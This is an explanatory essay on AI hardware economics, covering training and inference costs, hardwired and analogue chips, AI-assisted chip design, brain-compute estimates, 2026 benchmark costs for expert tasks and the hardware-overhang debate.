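A model with 8 billion weights needs 16 billion operations per token for inference and 48 billion for training. Training it on 10 trillion tokens would take about 15 years on a chip that performs a quadrillion operations per second. Training therefore requires many chips with fast links between them.

Memory needs grow even more. At two bytes per weight, inference with this model takes 16 gigabytes, not counting the key-value cache. A common training method uses 16 bytes per weight:

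- two for the working copy
- two for the newly calculated change
- four for a more precise copy that accumulates the changes
- eight for two running averages that set the size of each step

This comes to 128 gigabytes.

The chip also has to keep the intermediate values from each layer until the errors come back. A model with 480 layers of 4,096 inputs each has about 8 billion weights. At two bytes per input, the chip has to keep about 3.9 megabytes per token, so a batch of a million tokens needs about 3.9 terabytes, almost 250 times as much as the working weights. Engineers reduce this by splitting up the batch or by discarding some values and recalculating them, though recalculating can raise the six operations to about eight.

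Training also needs more precise numbers. In the first section's example, one training step moved a weight from 0.8 to 0.825. If the eight possible values of a 3-bit weight are evenly spaced from −1 to 1, both 0.8 and 0.825 round to 0.714, so the step has no effect.

Training a neural network takes more memory and longer numbers than running it, as well as circuits for the backward pass. A specialised chip can provide all of these, so training doesn't require a general-purpose processor. A chip can't train if its designers left these features out to save money, as Google did with its first TPU, or if its weights can't be changed.

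### Learning on a chip with fixed weights

A hardwired-model chip can still acquire new skills and information through its small writable memory. One way is to load low-rank adapters, the small sets of extra weights that the HC1 accepts. Training an adapter takes about four operations per built-in weight per token, instead of the six needed to train the built-in weights too, because the changes to those weights don't have to be calculated. Memory use falls much further. For a layer with 4,096 inputs and outputs, the adapter described earlier has 131,072 weights. At 16 bytes per weight, training the adapter takes 2.1 megabytes, compared with 268 megabytes for the whole layer.

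Training an adapter still requires passing errors backwards through the built-in layers. A chip made only for inference has no circuits for that, so the training has to happen on a programmable chip. The owner would normally use a GPU to simulate the inference chip, including its coarse weights, and then copy the trained adapter to the inference chip.

A language model can also learn from its context, the text it is currently working with. If the prompt contains a few solved examples or the manual for a new machine, the model can often apply them to a new question without any change to its weights. The information is stored in the key-value cache, where a 50,000-token manual takes up 6.6 gigabytes for Llama 3.1 8B, more than twice the space the model's weights would take at 3 bits each. The model loses what it has learned when the operator clears the cache.

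External memory lasts longer. The model can write notes to an ordinary disk, and a search program can later put the relevant ones into the prompt. The store can grow without limit, but the model has to reread the notes each time it uses them. A fixed model can also write programs for a CPU and reuse them, which extends what the whole system can do.

These methods add knowledge and habits more easily than general ability. A small model with good notes may reproduce a company's procedures perfectly and still fail at a problem that a larger model would solve. But within a generation of models, fixed weights hinder learning less than the critic suggests.

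### Weights that belong to one device

Some proposed hardware has the opposite problem. It can learn, but no one can simply copy what it has learned. Hinton calls this mortal computation. Hinton (2023) explains in *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence* that digital computers use a lot of energy and precise manufacturing to make every copy of a chip behave identically, so that the same weights work on any copy. The model is immortal in the sense that it survives the loss of any particular machine.

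Giving up this guarantee would allow cheap analogue chips that differ from one another in unknown ways, with each one learning to use its own peculiarities. Suppose a connection needs an effective weight of 0.6. On one device, a flaw makes the connection 1.2 times as strong as its setting, so training settles on 0.5. On another device, the same connection is only 0.9 times as strong as its setting, so copying the 0.5 gives an effective weight of 0.45. With errors like this in billions of connections, the copied network would probably fail, so the first device's knowledge is lost when that device breaks.

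Hinton expects huge savings in energy and manufacturing cost, and thinks this may be the only way to run a network with a trillion weights on a few watts. Training is difficult because backpropagation needs an exact description of the calculation that produced the output, and nobody has one for a chip with unknown flaws. An alternative is to change the weights at random and keep the changes that help. But if billions of weights change at once, the effect of any one is very hard to detect, so the steps have to become tiny.

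The forward-forward algorithm is Hinton's attempt to avoid both problems. Each layer sees real data and false data, such as an image of a 7 with the label 7 and the same image with the label 4. The layer squares its outputs and adds them up, and Hinton calls the total its goodness. Training raises the goodness for real data and lowers it for false data. The layer's estimate of the probability that the data are real is

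p = 1 / (1 + e^−(goodness − threshold))

If the outputs are 1, 2 and 0.5, the goodness is 1 + 4 + 0.25 = 5.25. With a threshold of 4, p is about 0.78, and for real data the layer would adjust its weights to raise p further. The layer then rescales its outputs to a standard overall size before passing them on, so that the next layer can't use their size alone to identify real data. The method needs no backward pass, and it still works if an unknown process changes the data between two layers. In principle, that process could even be the fixed layers of a hardwired chip, with trainable layers between them.

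Hinton tested the method only on small networks, simulated on digital computers. On handwritten digits, a network with four hidden layers had an error rate of 1.36%, about the same as typical networks trained with backpropagation, but it took 60 passes through the data, compared with about 20 for backpropagation. On small colour photographs, the method's error rate was 41% to 46%, compared with 37% to 39% for backpropagation. Hinton did not expect the method to replace backpropagation where power is plentiful, and did not know whether it would work for large networks.

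Knowledge can still move between mortal devices through distillation, in which a new device learns to imitate an old one's answers, including the probabilities the old one gives to wrong answers. If the old device gives a photograph a 90% chance of showing a cat, 9% a dog and 1% a car, the new one can learn from this that cats look more like dogs than like cars.

Training a new device this way is far slower than copying weights to it. A connection that carries one gigabyte per second can transfer 16 gigabytes of weights in 16 seconds. If a new device had to train on 100 billion tokens at 10,000 tokens per second, it would need almost four months, and so would every further device. Identical chips can also process different texts at the same time and combine their weight changes, which is how large clusters train a single model. Devices with different flaws can't combine their weight changes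 directly. Mortal hardware therefore seems better suited to a cheap machine that stays in one place, such as a household robot, than to the rapid development of new models. It would become more useful if engineers found a way to measure each device's flaws and convert the weights accordingly.

### An AI researcher does not have to change itself

AI researchers normally design a new model, train it on other machines and then switch to it. An AI system could do the same, so it could run on a chip with fixed weights while it wrote the training program for its successor. It would not have to rewrite the algorithm it runs on, which is what the critic pictured.

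Eth and Davidson examine this kind of self-improvement by asking what would happen if AI systems could do all the work of AI researchers while the supply of computing hardware stayed constant. Better software would let the same hardware run more or better AI researchers, who would improve the software again. Diminishing returns would slow this feedback, since the easiest improvements come first. They conclude from past data on software progress and the growth of research effort that the feedback is probably strong enough for progress to accelerate. They acknowledge that software progress is hard to measure and that their model is simple.

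The number of AI researchers could be very large. A text that Cannell answered on the forum LessWrong, under the name jacob_cannell, gives figures for Llama 3 70B. Meta trained this model on about 24,000 GPUs, and one H100 can generate about 2,000 tokens per second when running a model. At 40 tokens per second for each copy, the training cluster could therefore run

24,000 × 2,000 / 40 = 1.2 million copies

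GPUs can run AI systems that do research and can also carry out those systems' experiments, but a GPU can't do both at the same time. Eth and Davidson consider limited computing power for experiments one of the two main obstacles to accelerating progress, along with the time it takes to train each new model. Specialised inference chips would ease the first obstacle by running the AI researchers, which would free the GPUs for experiments.

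Experiments with new designs need programmable hardware, because nobody knows in advance which operations a new idea will use. This limits how much a laboratory can save with special-purpose chips. Suppose it spends 80% of its computing budget on running and training settled designs and 20% on trying new ones. If special-purpose chips did the settled work for a tenth of the price, its total spending would fall to 28% of the original budget. Even if the settled work were free, spending would fall only to 20%.

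Eth and Davidson think that AI could produce much better AI systems within months. If so, a chip with one model hardwired into it would spend much of its life running a model that is worse at research than newer ones.

### AI systems that design chips

To design a chip, engineers describe the circuit in a programming language, verify that it does what it should, arrange the parts on the silicon, and send the finished design to a factory, a step known as tape-out. Verification takes up to 70% of the total effort, according to SemiAnalysis' *The EDA Primer From RTL to Silicon*. Chips become about 50% more complex each year, while designers become only about 20% more productive. At those rates, the effort needed to design a new chip grows by 25% a year and doubles about every three years.

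AI has been taking over parts of chip design for some time. Engineers assemble chips from small standard circuits called cells. Preparing these cells used to take 8 to 10 people weeks or months, but AI on a single GPU now does it overnight, according to Nvidia's Bill Dally, quoted in Communications of the ACM.

The best-known case of 2026 is Jalapeño, an inference accelerator and OpenAI's first chip of its own. Axios reported in *OpenAI fires up "Jalapeño," its first homegrown AI chip* (2026) that OpenAI did the core design and the chip company Broadcom contributed its knowledge of areas including connections between chips. Going from initial design to tape-out took nine months, according to the companies' announcement, which Techtime quotes in *This May Be the Fastest ASIC Development Cycle Ever Achieved*. In September OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, confirmed that the company's own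 models had helped with the design, according to Forkast.

The AI's share of this speed seems modest. In an interview described in *Behind OpenAI's 9-Month Chip* (2026), OpenAI's co-founder Greg Brockman explained that the models searched for better settings for components that engineers had already optimised. This made the components considerably smaller and saved weeks, not years. Futurum Group's *Jalapeño in Nine Months* gives much of the credit to Broadcom, which had spent a decade developing its packaging methods and years making accelerators for other customers.

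Cadence, Synopsys and Siemens, which sell chip design software, now all offer AI agents that help design chips. Downing (2026), in *The state of agentic AI in chip design tools in 2026*, finds that the companies mean different things by "autonomous" and that all the agents still rely on the older design tools. Downing also reports, in *Synopsys debuts Autopilot platform for developing chips autonomously using AI* (2026), that Synopsys plans to make a set of seven specialised agents generally available by the end of 2026.

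In October Nvidia and the start-up ChipAgents published a deliberately hard test of chip design. The best agent, which used Anthropic's Fable 5.1, scored 16.6%, according to The Information's *Nvidia and ChipAgents Launch Evaluation For AI-Powered Chip Design*. The low score may be partly due to a lack of examples to learn from. Huxiu's *RSI 的新闭环* (2026), an overview written by investors, notes that most real designs are the private property of chip companies. But it also reports that AI is cutting the usual 18-to-24-month design cycle to less than a year.

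Faster design shortens only part of the wait for a new chip. OpenAI began testing Jalapeño in June 2026 and planned to put it to work towards the end of the year, so at least six months of testing and preparation followed the nine months of design. If AI had finished the design in a day, those six months and the time in the factory would still have remained, whereas new software for a GPU can be ready within hours. With algorithms improving threefold a year, the computing needed for a given result falls almost fourfold over those 15 months and 1.7-fold over the last six.

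The same AI tools can also improve general-purpose chips. In November a start-up announced Frostbite, a new CPU architecture that it said AI agents had designed from scratch. *AI agents design an entirely new CPU architecture from scratch, startup claims* (Downing, 2026) reports that Frostbite delivered 4.59 times the performance per watt of an in-order core, a simple processor that executes instructions strictly in sequence. On the 15 test programs that AI had not tuned for the new design, the figure was 3.83 times. Both figures come from tests before manufacture, and the core used for comparison is simpler than those in faster CPUs. If AI improves programmable processors as much as specialised ones, the gap between them will stay the same however quickly new designs appear.

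## How much cheaper human-level AI could become

A chip that costs a tenth as much could make AI cheaper than a person if an hour of human-level thinking takes hundreds of dollars' worth of computing, but it would hardly matter if the hour takes a few cents' worth. For decades, the main way to estimate how much computing such thinking takes was to study the brain. The prices that AI companies now charge for expert work offer a second way.

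### Estimates from the brain

Moravec started with the retina, the thin layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. The retina processes about ten images a second, each with about a million points, and detects edges or movement at every point. Robot vision programs need about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina takes

100 × 1 million × 10 = 1 billion instructions per second

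or 1,000 MIPS. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, which gives 100 million MIPS, or 10¹⁴ instructions per second. As a check, Moravec used Deep Blue's rating of 3 million MIPS at chess. The two figures agree if the world champion, Garry Kasparov, who played about as well, could apply about a thirtieth of a brain's power to the game. Moravec found this plausible but offered no separate evidence for it.

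Bostrom counted synapses instead. The brain has about 10¹¹ neurons with 5,000 synapses each. If each synapse carries 100 signals a second and each signal contains 5 bits, the total is

10¹¹ × 5,000 × 100 × 5 = 2.5 × 10¹⁷

which Bostrom rounded to 10¹⁷ operations per second. This was meant as an upper limit, because large groups of neurons often have to fire together to be noticeable above the brain's background noise. Bostrom also saw no reason why the retina should be more wasteful than the rest of the brain, so Moravec's lower figure might be closer to the truth.

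In *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes*, Joseph Carlsmith (2020) summarised a study for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy that drew on conversations with more than 30 experts. Carlsmith assumed that neurons fire only 0.1 to 1 times a second. With 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses and 1 to 100 operations per signal, the brain would perform 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ operations per second. The firing rate explains much of the difference from Bostrom's estimate, since Bostrom's formula gives about 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ operations per second at Carlsmith's rates.

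Carlsmith thought it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ operations per second would be enough, and saw less than a 10% chance that more than 10²¹ are needed. Carlsmith also found weaknesses in the retina method. The retina does more than detect edges and movement, and neural networks that predict its output use 10,000 to 100,000 times as many operations as Moravec estimated, though they may use more than they need. The brain is also a thousand to a million times as large as the retina, depending on whether you compare mass, neurons, synapses or energy use.

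The next table converts these figures into dollars, assuming a GPU that costs $3 an hour and performs 2 × 10¹⁵ operations per second, as an H100 can with 8-bit numbers.

| Operations per second | Basis | GPUs needed | Cost per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁴ | Moravec's retina estimate | 0.05 | 15 cents |
| 10¹⁵ | Probably enough, according to Carlsmith | 0.5 | $1.50 |
| 10¹⁷ | Bostrom's upper limit | 50 | $150 |
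| 10²¹ | Probably more than necessary, according to Carlsmith | 500,000 | $1.5 million |

These costs are too low in practice, because they leave out training and assume that the multipliers are always busy and that memory is no obstacle. But they show that specialised hardware would matter most if human-level AI needed about 10¹⁷ operations per second. On GPUs, it would then be more expensive than most workers, and a tenfold saving would make it cheaper than most. At 10¹⁵, it would be cheaper than most workers even on GPUs.

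### The dispute between Byrnes and Cannell

Steven Byrnes, who works on AI safety, argued in *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023) that even 10¹⁴ operations per second is a very conservative upper limit on what human-level AI requires. Byrnes counted 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ signals through synapses per second and allowed one operation for each. Byrnes thought programmers who understood the brain's algorithm could perhaps reduce this by another factor of 100 by writing it directly for a chip, but gave no derivation for this number. Similarly, a laptop can multiply two numbers in a few clock cycles, but would take far longer to simulate every transistor of a pocket calculator doing the same multiplication.

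Nvidia's RTX 4090, a GPU for gaming computers, performs 8.3 × 10¹³ operations per second. Byrnes therefore gave a 75% chance that one gaming computer could run an AI as good at science as the mathematician John von Neumann, at human speed. The estimate assumes that researchers have had a few years to make the algorithm efficient.

Cannell accepted the figure of 10¹⁴ signals but replied that a GPU can't process only those signals. Its matrix units multiply whole grids of numbers, and in a grid that represents brain tissue most entries are zero, because most pairs of neurons have no connection. Cannell estimated that the grids would have at least ten times as many entries as the brain has synapses. The GPU would have to process all of them 100 times a second:

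10 × 10¹⁴ × 100 = 10¹⁷ operations per second

Only about one operation in a thousand would then correspond to a real signal. The gap between 10¹⁴ and 10¹⁷ is therefore an estimate of how much computation specialised hardware could save. If Cannell is right, a chip that computed only where signals arrive, as the brain does, could do the same job with a thousandth of the operations. If Byrnes is right, programmers can get much of that saving on existing GPUs by finding a suitable algorithm.

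They also disagreed about memory. Cannell calculated that a GPU running one copy of a brain-sized network would have to read 10¹⁴ bytes per second, 100 times as many as an RTX 4090 can. Byrnes thought the brain stores at most 10 gigabytes of useful information, which the card could read 100 times a second. In 2024 Byrnes raised this limit to 100 gigabytes because of people such as Kim Peek, who is said to have memorised at least 9,000 books almost word for word. A 100-gigabyte model would not fit in the card's 24 gigabytes of memory, but Byrnes kept the original conclusion, partly because a person uses only a small part of what they know at any moment.

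Cannell answered that the amount of information is a poor guide to the size of an efficient circuit, because information stored compactly takes more computing to use. Byrnes tested this against GPT-3, a language model from 2020 with 175 billion weights. By Byrnes' count, GPT-3 uses about 3 × 10¹¹ operations for something like one thought, while the language areas of the brain use ten times as many. Cannell's figures were 8 × 10¹¹ for GPT-3 and between 3 × 10¹¹ and 3 × 10¹² for the brain, which makes the two about equal.

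Neither count shows a thousandfold penalty for language on a GPU, which supports Byrnes on arithmetic. But comparing a thought with one pass through GPT-3 is very rough, and GPT-3 was well below human level at most work. Cannell's point about memory still holds for a GPU that serves one user.

### Is the brain near the physical limit?

Cannell argues in *Brain Efficiency* that the brain is about as efficient as a conventional computer can be, given that it runs on about 10 watts. If so, even a perfect AI chip could not use much less energy than a brain for the same work. Human-level AI would then arrive near the end of hardware progress, leaving little room for rapid improvement afterwards.

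The argument starts from Landauer's limit, the minimum energy a computer must give off as heat to erase one bit, which is about 0.02 electronvolts at room temperature. Cannell holds that reliable switching takes up to 1 electronvolt. *Brain Efficiency* treats a wire as a row of tiles about a nanometre long, each using that much energy to pass a bit to the next. Moving a bit one millimetre then takes around 100 femtojoules (thousandths of a picojoule). On this basis the brain's wiring needs 0.1 to 1 watt and its synapses need about the same, so the brain would be within roughly a factor of ten of the limit.

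The same model explains why GPUs use so much more energy than the brain. Reading 10¹⁵ bits of synapse strengths from memory 3 centimetres away takes about 3,000 joules. Doing this 100 times a second takes 300 kilowatts, 30,000 times the brain's power. *Brain Efficiency* predicts that a group of about 1,000 GPUs will run about 1,000 brain-sized systems at once, which reduces the power to about a kilowatt each. Closing the remaining gap would require chips that store each weight where they use it.

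Critics mainly disputed the physics. *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation* points out that a computer can in principle recover most of the energy that represents a bit, and has to lose only Landauer's minimum. Moving a bit has no minimum energy loss. By this estimate, multiplying two 8-bit numbers needs less than 0.32 electronvolts, while Cannell had estimated about 6,000. Cannell replied that the claim was only about conventional computers, which don't recover this energy, and agreed to say so more clearly. Nobody has a practical computer that recovers it, so the objection weakens the claim about physics more than the forecast for the next few years.

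Other objections apply to conventional wires too. *Brain Efficiency Cannell Prize Contest Award Ceremony* reports on a contest that drew more than 100 technical comments. Byrnes argued there that the tile model is wrong because the voltage on a short wire rises along its whole length almost at once, so nothing copies the bit from tile to tile. Another winner, spxtr, calculated the losses in a 100-metre coaxial cable. If 1 watt goes in, the cable loses 0.906 watts as heat and can carry about 160 billion bits per second, so the loss is

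0.906 watts ÷ 160 billion bits per second ÷ 100,000 millimetres ≈ 0.06 femtojoules per bit per millimetre

Cannell's lower limit was about 10. The organiser, who had once given a talk supporting Cannell's view, concluded that the tile model "seems likely invalid" but still thought the points about design tradeoffs were important.

Two experts whom Open Philanthropy interviewed also doubted that the brain is near the limit. Jess Riedel thought it very unlikely (*Discussions with Dr. Jess Riedel*, 2020), and David Wolpert noted that a neuron uses very complicated machinery to send a single bit (*A conversation with Professor David Wolpert*, 2020). But the brain still learns and adapts with orders of magnitude less energy than today's AI systems use, according to *Looking to the brain to improve energy efficiency of AI* (Toyoizumi, Lau and colleagues, 2026).

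The dispute matters less to the cost of human-level AI than it seems. Byrnes calculated that a machine using 1,000 times the brain's power, or 20 kilowatts, would use $2 of electricity an hour at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour.

### What expert work costs in 2026

*TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) tested AI systems on 50 unpublished calculations from theoretical physics. The models could search the web and write programs but got no hints.

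| Model | Correct answers out of 50 | Total cost | Cost per correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | 49 | $116.28 | $2.37 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 46 | $240.43 | $5.23 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 34 | $95.01 | $2.79 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash (open model) | 27 | $37.42 | $1.39 |

A world expert in the right speciality would need about a day or less for a typical problem. One problem took about a day even for a physicist who had helped write the paper it came from, and Chandra and colleagues estimate that other experts would have needed several days. If an expert's time costs $50 an hour, an eight-hour day costs $400, about 170 times GPT-6 Astra's average of $2.33 per problem.

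At these prices, using AI on existing hardware already achieves most of the possible saving. A chip that is ten times cheaper could lower the cost from $2.33 to 23 cents, a small gain compared with the $398 the buyer saves by not paying the expert. But these calculations had definite answers, and experts had already found and formulated the problems.

Longer and less certain tasks cost more. In *FrontierPhysics* (2026), which tests models on complete research tasks, GPT-6 Astra at its highest setting took 1.73 hours and cost $26.91 per task on average. Half the tasks cost $15.24 or less, but the most expensive 5% cost over $90. The choice of model can affect cost as much as a new chip. On one group of engineering tasks in *PhysDesignBench* (2026), GPT-6 Astra scored 0.417 at $32.98 per task, while GPT-6.1 Sol scored 0.399 at $4.59.

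Unsolved problems are more expensive still, because the buyer also pays for failed attempts. *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) gave a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra one attempt at each of 68 open conjectures, with an intended limit of $300 per attempt. The model resolved two within that limit. Because of a pricing mistake, the actual limit was about $550, so the unsuccessful attempts cost more than $35,000 in total.

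The price of a given level of AI ability has fallen much faster than the price of tokens. Du (2026) found that token prices fell about 600-fold between 2020 and 2026. The cheapest class of models halved in price every 1.1 years, while the prices of the most advanced models showed almost no steady fall. Epoch AI found that the price of matching GPT-4 on a set of PhD-level science questions fell 40-fold per year, and that prices for other levels of ability fell between 9-fold and 900-fold per year. At 40-fold per year, a tenfold cheaper chip equals about seven and a half months of price decline. Some of the decline comes from better chips, and the fastest rates may not last.

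### How other costs limit the saving

Specialised hardware lowers only part of the cost of AI, and Amdahl's law limits savings in money just as it limits savings in time. If the hardware makes 60% of the total cost 100 times cheaper (a gain G of 100), the total falls only about 2.5-fold:

1 / ((1 − 0.6) + 0.6/100) ≈ 2.5

Raising G from 100 to a million would barely change the result, because the other 40% of the cost stays the same.

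Epoch AI estimates that of the $9.7 billion Anthropic spent in 2025, $4.1 billion went to computing for research and development, $2.7 billion to inference, and $2.9 billion to staff and everything else. Only part of the research computing went into training finished models. According to Epoch AI, that share was about 10% at OpenAI in 2024, and the rest went into experiments, generating training data and other research. The middle row of the next table assumes that Anthropic's share was also 10%.

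| What becomes cheaper | Share of cost | Total saving if G = 10 | Total saving if G = 100 | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inference | 28% | 1.33 times | 1.38 times | 1.39 times |
| Inference and final training runs | 32% | 1.41 times | 1.47 times | 1.47 times |
| All computing | 70% | 2.7 times | 3.3 times | 3.3 times |

The last row is optimistic, because experiments with new designs need programmable hardware. The savings would be smaller at companies with fewer customers. Inference made up 12% of spending at the Chinese developer MiniMax and 3% at its competitor Z.ai, so free inference would have cut their total costs by only that much.

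Anthropic has grown a great deal since then. In the third quarter of 2026 it spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports revenue of $17 billion and an operating loss, so the company's total costs exceeded $17 billion. If the two figures use the same accounting, computing was less than 59% of the total, and making it 100 times cheaper would have reduced total costs by a factor of at most 2.4.

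These figures are for a whole company. The cost of adding one more AI worker is mostly for the data centre, because research and most salaries don't rise with every extra copy of a model. In the cluster of 10,000 H100s that Liu and colleagues priced, 57% of the three-year cost was for chips, 35% for servers, networking and buildings, and 8% for electricity. If the chips cost a hundredth as much, the cluster would be only 2.3 times cheaper, so the 8.57-fold saving of the hardwired design also depended on needing fewer servers.

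The user also has costs besides inference. If a physicist spends half an hour, worth $25, checking an answer that GPT-6 Astra produced for $2.33, inference is less than 9% of the total, and even free inference would make the checked answer only 1.09 times cheaper. If the AI worked unchecked, inference could be nearly the whole cost and the saving could approach G.

### What cheaper inference would change

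Cheaper AI would probably lead people mainly to use more of it rather than spend less on it. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports an estimate that the supply of tokens is growing three- to fourfold per year and demand about tenfold. At those rates, chips that produced ten times as many tokens for the same money would offset about two years of growth in the shortage. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) describes how spending keeps rising because usage grows faster than costs fall.

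A company with ten times as many tokens could run ten times as many copies of a model at once. This helps most when the work divides into separate parts, such as checking thousands of programs for errors. The benefit is less direct in research, where many copies can try different ideas but compete for the same computers to test them.

Faster chips would shorten tasks, but by less if the model spends part of its time waiting for tools. In *FrontierPhysics*, GPT-6 Astra took an average of 104 minutes per task and used tools 194 times, for example to run a program. If it spent all of that time writing tokens, a chip ten times as fast would cut the task to about 10 minutes. If it spent half the time waiting for tools, the task would still take about 57 minutes.

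A buyer could also let a model reason for longer or make more attempts. The pricing mistake in *FrontierMath Erdős* was a small test of this. It raised the limit from $300 to about $550, which let the model resolve three conjectures instead of two, with the additional one costing $405. A cheaper chip would help with conjectures this hard, but most attempts would still fail.

Some limits have little to do with the price of tokens. Chandra and colleagues found that current systems were poor at choosing interesting problems and at switching to a related problem when the first proved too hard. Running the same model more cheaply wouldn't necessarily fix these weaknesses. Cheaper inference also can't replace a slow laboratory experiment, and it doesn't lower the cost of training unless the same chips can also train models.

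### The hardware overhang

A hardware overhang exists when the world has far more computing power than human-level AI needs, and only the right algorithm is missing. Once someone finds that algorithm, it could run almost immediately on a huge number of existing chips. AI would then change the world faster than if chips were scarce, and governments would find it harder to control. Some people conclude that it would be safer to develop human-level AI early, before more chips accumulate. Byrnes cites Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, who argued in 2023 that, for this reason, shorter timelines would probably lead to a slower takeoff.

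The size of any overhang depends on how much computation the brain is estimated to perform. According to Epoch AI, the chip company Broadcom shipped Google-designed TPUs equivalent to 2 million H100s in the third quarter of 2026. At 2 × 10¹⁵ operations per second for each H100, these TPUs could match 40 million brains if a brain needs 10¹⁴ operations per second, but only 40,000 if it needs 10¹⁷.

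Byrnes disagrees that hurrying would help. If one gaming computer is enough for human-level AI, the overhang is already enormous, and developing the algorithm a few years earlier would hardly reduce it. This reply depends on Byrnes' low estimate of the computing power required. If matching a brain takes 10¹⁷ operations per second on a GPU, chips are still scarce and each year of production matters more.

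Another objection is that the first human-level systems will be so inefficient that they barely run on the largest computers. There would then be no overhang at the start, and by the time more efficient versions arrived, the world would already have AI to help manage them. Byrnes answers that researchers do far more experiments on small computers than on large ones, so a start-up or university group could find a much more efficient algorithm first. So far the largest developers have mostly improved AI by using more computing power as soon as they could get it, which leaves less spare computing power for running a new algorithm.

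Even so, training creates a smaller overhang. Raising a child to be a 20-year-old engineer takes about 20 times as much brain activity as one year of the engineer's work. Byrnes cites Holden Karnofsky's estimate that the corresponding ratio for AI could be several hundred million. The computers that train a model can therefore run a great many copies of it once training ends.

The shortage of computing power also weakens the argument. Most AI chips are already in use, so a new system would have to take them over from paying customers. It could do so quickly if its work were worth more than theirs.

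Specialised hardware can make an overhang smaller or larger. If the world's AI chips became more specialised, a very different algorithm would have less hardware to run on. But a new algorithm that suited the existing accelerators would have more computing power available than GPUs could have provided for the same money. Chips designed for the new algorithm would bring a further gain, but only after the usual time needed to design and make them.
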